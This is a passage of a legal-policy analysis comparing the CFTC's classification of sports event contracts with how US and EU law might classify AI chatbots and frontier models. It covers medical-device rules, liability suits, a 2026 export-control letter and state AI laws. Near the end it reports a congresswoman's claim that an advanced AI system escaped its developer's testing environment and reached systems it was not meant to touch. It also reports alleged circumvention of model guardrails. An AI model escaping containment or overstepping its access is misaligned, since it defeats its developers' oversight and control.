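"Gaming" and "involve" are statutory terms, so judges will interpret them without deferring to the CFTC. They will probably accept the agency's definitions anyway, since one judge had already reached much the same reading on her own. The states also have little reason to object, because the CFTC's definition treats sports contracts as gaming, which is what the states have always argued.

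The October proposal on swaps is far weaker. Congress let regulators "further define" the term, and the CFTC can argue that this is an express grant, but a power to fill in a definition does not include the power to extend it. If the Ninth Circuit is right about what "associated with" an economic consequence means, the agency cannot bring a football result within the definition by listing it there. If Kalshi's broader reading is right, the agency has to explain how it may exclude sportsbook bets. Congress also gave the agency no power to decide whether federal law displaces state gambling law, and the Sixth Circuit has ruled against Kalshi on that question however the contracts are classified.

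The agency's own history makes persuasion harder:

| CFTC action | What it counted as gaming | Sports contracts | Election contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 rule | Left undefined | "Shall not list", if they are gaming | Unclear |
| 2012 order against Nadex | Gambling, including on elections | Not at issue | Banned |
| 2023 order against Kalshi | Staking money on a contest of others | Not at issue | Banned |
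| 2024 proposal | Bets on sports, elections and awards | Banned by category | Banned by category |
| 2026 proposal and rule | Games that people play | Open to review, usually allowed | Outside the review |

An agency may lawfully change its position if it admits the change and gives good reasons. The CFTC did this in June, when it took the preliminary view that its 2012 reasoning had been incorrect. The reversal does it little harm on elections, because it lost in court, dropped its appeal and adopted a reading close to the judge's, which is how an agency should respond to a defeat.

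The change on sports is harder to present that way, because no court had told the CFTC to allow sports contracts. In May 2024 the agency proposed to ban them all, and by June 2026 it thought most of them were acceptable. In between, a new president took office and the agency got a new chairman. The CFTC points to new evidence, including surveillance data and the exchanges' handling of attempted manipulation, but it has that evidence only because it let the contracts trade without finishing a review.

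*Loper Bright* also affects how long each part will last. If the Supreme Court decides what "swap" means, a later chairman cannot undo the decision by writing a rule. But a new commission that wanted to ban sports contracts could rewrite the public-interest factors, as this one rewrote its predecessor's.

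## Which legal category an AI product falls into

Suppose a woman tells a general-purpose chatbot that one of her calves has been swollen and sore since a long flight. The chatbot replies that she has probably strained a muscle and should rest it, but she has a blood clot, which later breaks loose and reaches her lungs. A Florida pastor makes a similar complaint in a suit against OpenAI, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off treatment until he had a massive clot in his lungs.

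American law has at least five categories that might cover the answer about the calf: medical device, practice of medicine, consumer product, service and speech. Judges can choose among them as they did with sports contracts, by reading the words of a definition, asking what the law is for, or asking what the new thing most resembles. Nobody seems to have published this comparison with the swap cases.

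### A medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. The statutory definition covers software "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease", or in its treatment or prevention, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. Those words could cover a hospital program that reminds doctors to order a vaccination. In 2016 Congress narrowed the definition in the 21st Century Cures Act, which excludes software that meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency reads them:

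1. The software does not acquire or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern of readings from a sensor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional check the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

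The woman with the sore calf is not a health care professional. The FDA states that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Its examples include a program that calculates insulin doses for a diabetic.

The company's best reply is about the word "intended". It can argue that it built the chatbot to answer all kinds of questions and that it tells users to see a doctor. But the FDA does not have to accept a disclaimer, because it can infer a product's intended use from advertising and other evidence. A company that promoted its chatbot as a way to skip the waiting room would be in Kalshi's position. Kalshi advertised legal sports betting in all 50 states, which helped persuade the Ninth Circuit that it was selling bets. Without such evidence, the company has a respectable argument based on the text.

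Even if a nurse used the chatbot, whether it met the criteria could change from one message to the next. The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. It is worried about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. A swollen calf may or may not be urgent, and the chatbot has to answer before anyone knows. If the nurse uploads a phone photo of the leg, the software also fails the first criterion, because the FDA counts any image that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image.

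The FDA draws some very fine distinctions. It will leave alone software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it regulates the software as a device if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

Language models also have trouble with the fourth criterion even when a decision isn't urgent. A chatbot can list sources, but its maker usually cannot show which facts about the patient produced the answer. The FDA recommends that the maker describe the method, the data and the clinical testing in plain language. In one of its examples, software for planning follow-up after a mammogram remains a device partly because the doctor cannot see which variables influenced the recommendation.

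The FDA has changed how it treats software that gives a single specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Its 2022 guidance classed such software as a device. In 2023, a coalition of interested companies asked the agency to withdraw that guidance. The FDA refused in January 2025 and defended its position, then loosened it a year later, as the National Law Review points out. The agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the change significant but "a bit confusing", because both versions of the guidance state that software giving a specific output or directive fails the third criterion.

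Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. That seems right for chatbots that talk to patients, whose legal position hardly changed. Because the shift is not fundamental, a later FDA could also resume enforcement without a new law. The guidance is not binding, and since *Loper Bright* a judge would interpret the four criteria without deferring to the agency. The judge might find the FDA less persuasive because it reversed itself within a year, much as the CFTC's changes of position weaken its case on sports contracts.

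### The practice of medicine

States license doctors and generally define the practice of medicine broadly enough to include telling people what is wrong with them and how to treat it. The answer about the calf fits that definition. It also resembles a clinic visit, since the woman described her symptoms and received a diagnosis. A home medical encyclopedia covers strained muscles and blood clots too, but its reader has to work out for herself which one she has.

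It is hard to say who would be practising. Licensing laws are written for a person who has trained, passed examinations and can lose the licence. The FDA's definition of a health care professional likewise begins with "an individual". A court would therefore have to find a person or company behind the chatbot. That could be the developer that trained the model, a second firm that built it into a health app, or perhaps nobody except the user who asked.

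The Ninth Circuit dealt with a similar problem under the federal anti-hacking law in the summer of 2026. It held that a person, not an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf), is "accessing" a computer. According to Techdirt, the hard part is working out which person. If judges read medical licensing laws the same way, they would apply them to the company rather than the chatbot.

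States license doctors to protect patients from incompetent advice, which is a good reason to apply licensing laws to a company that answers medical questions from millions of people. But a strict reading of those laws would also stop a chatbot from correctly telling the woman to go to hospital, and some of the people who ask have no doctor to consult. Legislators could balance these concerns by setting standards for the advice, but a judge applying a licensing law can mostly only allow or forbid it.

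### A product, a service or speech

Whether the law treats a chatbot as a product, a service or speech determines what an injured person has to prove. In most states the maker of a defective product can owe damages even if it was careful, while a service provider owes them only if it was negligent. If the chatbot's answer is speech, the First Amendment may block some claims.

American courts considered bad health advice in print long before chatbots. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. The calf answer resembles both. It consists of sentences, like the encyclopedia, but the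 woman used it as a tool for one decision, like the chart.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major case to raise these questions about a chatbot. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself after long conversations with a character based on *Game of Thrones* on Character.AI, an app for talking to artificial characters. She sued Character Technologies and Google for product liability, negligence and wrongful death, among other claims.

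The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its app was a service that produces protected expression. It also cited earlier cases in which courts had dismissed similar claims against media companies, some of them over suicides, according to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*. On 21 May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway of the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go forward, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

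Conway treated the app as a product only where Garcia's complaints were about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, and not where they were about the ideas in the conversations. Headlines such as *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* overstated the ruling. On the First Amendment, she wrote that she was "not prepared" to call the chatbot's output speech "at this stage", because the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. But she let the company assert its users' right to receive the output, according to MTSU's Free Speech Center.

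The second half of that ruling weakens the first, since users' right to receive speech covers the chatbot's output only if that output is speech. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls the decision unfortunate, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, calls the First Amendment analysis cursory. These criticisms are fair, because a reader's interest in a paragraph about blood clots does not depend on whether a person wrote it. But even if the output is protected speech, the company would still have to show that the protection defeats the claim. The First Amendment does not generally protect doctors from malpractice suits, though most of what they give patients is words.

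Conway's distinction between design and ideas worked well for Garcia, because a missing age check is separate from anything the chatbot wrote. It would help the woman with the clot much less, because her complaint is that the answer was wrong. Her lawyers could call this a design defect, arguing, for example, that a safe chatbot would always ask about breathlessness after a report of swelling. The company would reply that they were still attacking the content. Since the company's training shapes every answer, a court could accept either description.

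The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Later suits raise the same questions:

- A widow alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man who killed her husband in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replies that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October she argued that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.
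- Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs to copy the suit and legislators to draw on it, whoever wins.
- Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google for defamation over false statements by its AI. In July 2026 Google failed to have the case thrown out, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

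Starbuck's case depends on treating the output as a statement Google is responsible for, whereas Garcia did better by treating the app as a product. Plaintiffs choose whichever category suits their injury. Critics of the Garcia ruling worry about the number of such suits. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, raises the possibility that they will "extinguish the AI industry". So far the suits have produced early rulings and a settlement, which provide little evidence of whether that will happen.

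The methods point in different directions for the answer about the calf:

| Category | Words of the law | Purpose of the law | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device | Yes, if the maker intends medical use | Yes, since a wrong answer can injure someone | Weak; nearer to a reference book than a scanner |
| Practice of medicine | Probably, but the law expects a person | Yes, though a ban would also stop good advice | Strong; like a consultation |
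| Consumer product | Unclear; courts disagree about software | Yes, since the maker can best reduce the risk | Like a chart that pilots rely on |
| Service | Fits easily | Yes, but the victim has to prove negligence | Like a telephone advice line |
| Speech | Probably, since people read it as language | Yes, for the reader's interest in information | Like a page from an encyclopedia |

### The export control letter of June 2026

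In the chatbot suits, private plaintiffs propose a category and a judge decides. In June 2026, the US government on its own chose a category for two AI models and enforced it the same evening.

In April, Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model had advanced hacking skills. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed the National Security Agency to decide, through classified tests of hacking ability, when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order also stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance,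 or permitting requirement" for new models.

An 8 June article in Just Security explained that the order was only voluntary because the administration could not lawfully require permits unless it invoked an existing statute, which the order did not do, or got a new one from Congress.

Four days later the Commerce Department invoked an existing statute. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic received a directive on its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 at 5:21 pm on 12 June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Another American company had reportedly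 told officials that researchers could get around the models' safety guardrails and use their hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. It considered the reported weaknesses minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026).

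Commerce often uses letters like this to tell chip companies privately that they need a licence to supply a particular Chinese buyer, but it had never used one to control access to an AI model. This letter relied on a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on a rule against supplying foreign military intelligence.

The text of the export regulations gave Commerce the weakest support. The regulations control "technology", which means information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify the other item. They do list "models" as a form of technology, but Mayer Brown notes that the word has been there since at least 1996. It appears alongside blueprints and diagrams, so it plainly refers to engineering models. Commerce also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had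 advised companies that using software remotely was not an export if nobody transferred the technology or its source code. Congress is considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department lacks that power today, although legislators sometimes propose a bill to remove doubt.

Commerce had a stronger argument from the purpose of export controls, which is to keep dangerous capabilities from hostile governments. A foreign intelligence service could do a great deal with a model that finds unknown software flaws, even without a copy of it. But the rule on military intelligence concerns named countries such as China and Russia, while the letter covered a Canadian engineer working in California.

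The same AI product can resemble things that the law treats differently. A foreign customer typing questions to Fable 5 resembles someone using a rented computer, which Commerce had left alone. If the model writes working attack code on request, its answers look more like an exported weapon design. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the letter as applying laws on the transfer of technology to its mere use.

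The episode lasted 18 days. On 26 June a second letter let some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, but it did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

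Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its export control powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no judge ruled on the argument and others can still make it. Congress also exempted decisions under the export control statute from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that let PredictIt's traders challenge the CFTC. That exemption makes export control an unusually convenient category for a government that wants to act quickly and without explaining itself.

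### From voluntary framework to licensing

On the day of the second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" in a public post and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and makes the full argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The government decides which models need its attention, who may use them early and when the public may have them. After what happened to Anthropic, no developer could safely treat a government request as optional, so in his view the framework is "voluntary" in name only.

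The sequence of events supports him, since OpenAI changed its plans within two weeks of the letter and waited for approval. But the evidence comes from two companies in one summer, and OpenAI described its limited release as a short-term step. It had also spent months watching the government fight Anthropic over military contracts, so it may have feared more than export controls. Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

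Whatever it is called, the system lacks the features that make licensing tolerable for applicants. A company seeking a CFTC licence can read the core principles it has to meet and go to court if the agency refuses. The administration reportedly finished the AI framework in early August but did not publish it, and outsiders do not know which models it covers. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, is suing for information about the framework. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already called the June action "the worst version" of a licensing regime because it came after release and followed no agreed threshold.

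Conner accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and he wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with public disclosure and judicial review. This is the stronger part of his case. The worry about hacking was reasonable, and the June letter would have been much less troubling under a statute that defined the danger and gave Anthropic a hearing.

According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework also leaves out open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. This is a large gap because some of the most capable open models are Chinese, and their makers have no reason to volunteer. A later rule for open models would raise the speech question again. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks that recent rulings leave the federal government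 only a narrow path to regulating open models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing system either way. That advice is sensible because prompt decisions and access to a judge would improve the system even if weights turned out not to be speech.

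### The European Union's new category

The EU faced the same problem while drafting its AI law. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by intended use, so that software for screening job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. A model with no particular use did not clearly fit this scheme. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the negotiations, and the final AI Act of 2024 added a category for the "general-purpose AI model".

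Under the EU AI Act, a model is general-purpose if it shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. Since August 2025, its provider has had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

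The provider of a model has these duties however people later use the model. The EU regulates finished applications separately, according to their use. If a company sells the calf chatbot to diagnose leg pain, the chatbot comes under EU medical device law, and usually under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems as well. This approach fits AI better than the American options because the EU can regulate a model without pretending it is a blueprint.

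The new category's boundaries are still vague. "Significant generality" is no clearer than "potential economic consequence", and in 2025 the Commission had to issue guidelines explaining it. The guidelines rely largely on computing power, with a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* notes that regulators can measure computing power before a model exists, but that developers can stay under a threshold and later training can add abilities with little extra computing power. It recommends using the number only as a first screen, alongside tests of what the model can do. The drafting also took three years, and the obligations on general-purpose models started more than four years after the first proposal.

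The new category did not settle the older questions about how to classify a product. EU medical device law also depends on the maker's intended purpose, so a company that says it only built a general assistant can make the same argument there as in the United States. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, does settle one dispute by listing software as a product. Its preamble excludes information, including the contents of e-books, which is close to the line that Conway drew between design and ideas.

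### One payoff, many uses

When legislators define a category broadly to cover future inventions, as they did with swaps, they also cover old products that someone then has to exclude. Regulators excluded fire insurance in 2012 and sportsbooks in 2026, both by rule. Congress used the four criteria in the Cures Act to exclude medical software, which was slower but gave the exclusion a firmer legal basis than an agency rule. An AI statute that covered any software that makes predictions or recommendations would need similar exclusions, because it would cover spreadsheets and spam filters.

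An undefined word ends up in court if somebody has enough money at stake. "Gaming" took 13 years to reach a judge because few companies cared what it meant before Kalshi. "Covered frontier model" matters to some of the most valuable companies in the world from the start. It may still take years to reach a judge, because its definition depends on classified tests and the companies have reason to stay on good terms with the government.

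The comparison fails because the products are different. An event contract has one payoff, which the exchange writes down before anyone trades. The CFTC can read the terms of a contract on Sunday's game and classify it once for every buyer. A chatbot's maker does not know what the chatbot will write to the woman with the swollen calf, and the next user may want a poem or a tax form. Any single label will be wrong for most of what the model does. If the FDA classified a general-purpose model as a medical device because of the calf answer, it would be reviewing a product that people also use to write poetry. If it ignored the model because most of its output is unrelated to health, it would miss a very widely consulted source of medical advice.

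The FDA's partial solution for products with several functions is to regulate the medical functions and leave the rest. That works for a hospital program that lists its functions in a menu, but a general chatbot has no such list, so the agency would have to draw the line by what the company claims, what users ask or what the model can do. Claims are the easiest to check, but also the easiest for a company to change. For hacking, the model's abilities matter most, because one skilled user can do great harm whatever the company says the model is for. Regulators therefore have good reason to address hacking with rules for the model itself, as the EU does, and to judge health advice by how a company offers it and what happens to the people who follow it.

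Legal categories for AI products overlap more than they did for Kalshi, which hoped that classifying its contracts as swaps would exempt it from state gambling law altogether. A chatbot's answer can be speech and still give rise to a negligence claim. The chatbot can also be both a device that the FDA regulates and a product whose maker a state court holds liable, although federal approval of some devices blocks certain state claims. An AI company that wins on one category therefore usually still has to deal with the others, unless Congress makes one of them exclusive.

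## Federal and state authority over AI

Congress has not given any agency exclusive authority over AI. Federal agencies apply the laws they already have: the FDA regulates medical software, the Commerce Department controls exports, and the Federal Trade Commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In November 2026, the Justice Department formed a group to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). In September, Attorney General Todd Blanche had said of new AI laws, "We don't need it," and pointed to existing regulations (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*).

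States also apply general laws to AI. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that on 14 October the attorneys general of eight states filed coordinated suits against OpenAI, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing. They relied on state bans on unfair and deceptive trade practices. Such laws let a state punish a company for misleading the public, but they do not require companies to test models before release. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed specifically at AI developers.

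### Three state laws on one template

The three laws cover "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The laws also apply to frontier developers based outside the three states if people there can use their models.

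California's SB 53 sets two tiers of requirements. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on a new model, including its intended uses and restrictions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. A "large" frontier developer, with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report the results of its risk assessments. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The risk that a model will help someone make a biological weapon could meet that definition.

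| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
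| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office that can write rules | Attorney general only |

New York's law originally set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and agreed with the legislature to bring it closer to California's. The changes gave developers more consistent rules but cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, so the embarrassment of a published failure may deter it more than the fine.

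SB 53's $500 million threshold spares small companies, but it is based on sales, while the danger comes from the model. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, but it would not need a risk framework, however capable its model was.

### Attempts to displace state law

In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, that year's main tax and spending bill. The House passed the bill, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans had opposed the ban, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, writes in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats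 are ready to write them* (2026) that the White House then tried and failed to add the ban to a defense bill.

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and it cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The attorney general's memo creating the task force, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), quotes the president's complaint about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes".

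The order did not cancel any state law. According to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department would have to refer a state law to the task force, the Justice Department would have to sue, and a court would have to block the law. The Commerce Department missed its March deadline for listing the onerous laws and still had not published the list when the Justice Department first went to court, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

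That first case concerned Colorado's AI Act of 2024. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that it was the only state AI law the executive order named. The act imposed disclosure, reporting and prevention duties on companies that make or use algorithms for decisions such as mortgage lending and hiring. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to stop it, and the Justice Department joined the case in April 2026. The department objected that the act was meant to prevent discrimination but exempted algorithms designed to advance "diversity" or "redress historic discrimination".

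This argument rests on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and does not require a federal AI law. Jenner & Block point out that the department's complaint does not mention effects on other states, although the supposed patchwork of state laws was the main reason for the task force.

Colorado replaced the act on 14 May with a weaker law based on giving people notice, so no court ruled on the suit. The suit may have contributed to the change, but Colorado's legislators had already postponed the act once, in 2025. On 1 July the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had already repealed its act, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group,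 replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

In August the Justice Department supported xAI in a second case, a challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude pictures of real people (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). As of late November, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a ruling that federal law displaces a state AI law.

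Congress has meanwhile considered narrower bills. In June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. It drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In July they introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act.

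Unlike the 2025 ban, the bill would replace state duties with federal ones. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would have to publish a risk framework and undergo annual audits. The biggest spenders would also have to hire a licensed independent body to assess them continuously. Penalties would reach $1 million per violation per day, so a month-long violation could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

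In return, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the targets. But SB 53 is already in force, and a court could read "new" as leaving existing laws alone. Given the legal fight over the word "gaming", Congress should name the three laws in the statute itself.

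LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action on the bill since the day it was introduced and referred to committee, and the bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats won the House and the Senate in November. Trahan now proposes "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only less protective state laws. President Trump could still veto such a bill.

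### What preemption could rest on

Kalshi and the CFTC can cite a 1974 statute that gives the agency exclusive jurisdiction over futures and, since 2010, swaps on licensed exchanges. The federal government's position on AI is much weaker on almost every point, though nobody seems to have compared the two in print.

| | Sports contracts | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive federal jurisdiction | Yes, if the contracts are futures or swaps | None |
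| Federal licence | The exchange needs one | None |
| Federal supervision | CFTC rules on fraud, manipulation and reporting | Voluntary testing before release |
| Federal power to stop a product | Special Rule | None written for the purpose |
| State laws in dispute | Mostly old gambling laws | Laws written for AI since 2024 |

Express preemption is unavailable without a federal statute. Field preemption also fails, because a voluntary framework that the government has not published cannot occupy a field. Conflict preemption requires a federal rule that the state law obstructs, and the FTC is trying to find one in federal consumer protection law. Perhaps a state could force a company to make its model's answers misleading, and the FTC's theory would then work. But the theory gives no reason to displace SB 53, because publishing a safety framework does not deceive anybody.

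The CFTC's record in court suggests that judges would be skeptical of a weaker claim to federal authority over AI. The agency had an explicit grant of exclusive jurisdiction, but two of three appeals courts still ruled for the states. The Sixth Circuit did so even while assuming that sports contracts are swaps.

The federal government has one advantage in AI that the CFTC lacks with event contracts. The presumption against displacing state law, which Judge Roth relied on, is weaker for AI because states have regulated gambling for much longer. But courts use the presumption to interpret federal statutes, so it matters little until Congress passes one on AI.

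Opponents of the state laws could instead argue that the laws violate the Constitution. Under the dormant commerce clause, judges strike down state laws that discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate trade far more than they benefit the state. Illinois's audits will cover companies with no office in Illinois. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California ban on pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the pork sold in California came from other states.

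The First Amendment is probably the more serious threat. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderate certain kinds of content, finding that it probably compelled speech. An AI developer could make the same argument against a requirement to publish its views on catastrophic risk. If that argument succeeded, it would also endanger the FRONTIER Act's publication duties, and the resulting uniform rule could be that no government may require publication.

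### Authority that nobody has

When the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, Representative Erin Houchin said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had just escaped its developer's testing environment and reached systems "it was never supposed to touch" (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026). She thought such an incident should not be kept secret, but no federal law gave an agency general authority to demand a report. Under SB 53, a developer generally has to report losing control of a model only if this causes death or injury, so it may not have to report a harmless escape. Trahan wants the next version of her bill to cover near misses.

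No official has a power designed to stop a dangerous model. The state laws allow officials to collect reports and seek penalties, but not to order a developer to switch a model off. That is one reason the Commerce Department had to stretch export controls to cover Anthropic's models in June.

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and then go to court. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on those grounds, so the department could no longer use them to send a letter like the one it sent in June.

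Event contracts left New Jersey customers with much the same gap, though for a different reason. After the Third Circuit's ruling in April 2026, the state could not enforce its gambling laws against Kalshi, and the CFTC had the authority to review sports contracts but had not completed a review of any.

### Authority that two bodies claim

Colorado's original act shows the opposite problem. If Colorado had kept it and the FTC had adopted its policy statement, a company selling software to rank job applicants would have had a state duty to prevent discriminatory results, while the FTC maintained that federal law overrode that duty. David Sacks, then advising Trump on AI, objected to making models "alter truthful output". The company might therefore have worried about the FTC if it adjusted its rankings to satisfy Colorado, and about the state's attorney general if it did not. Kalshi was in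 a similar position in Utah, where it faced felony charges despite holding a federal licence.

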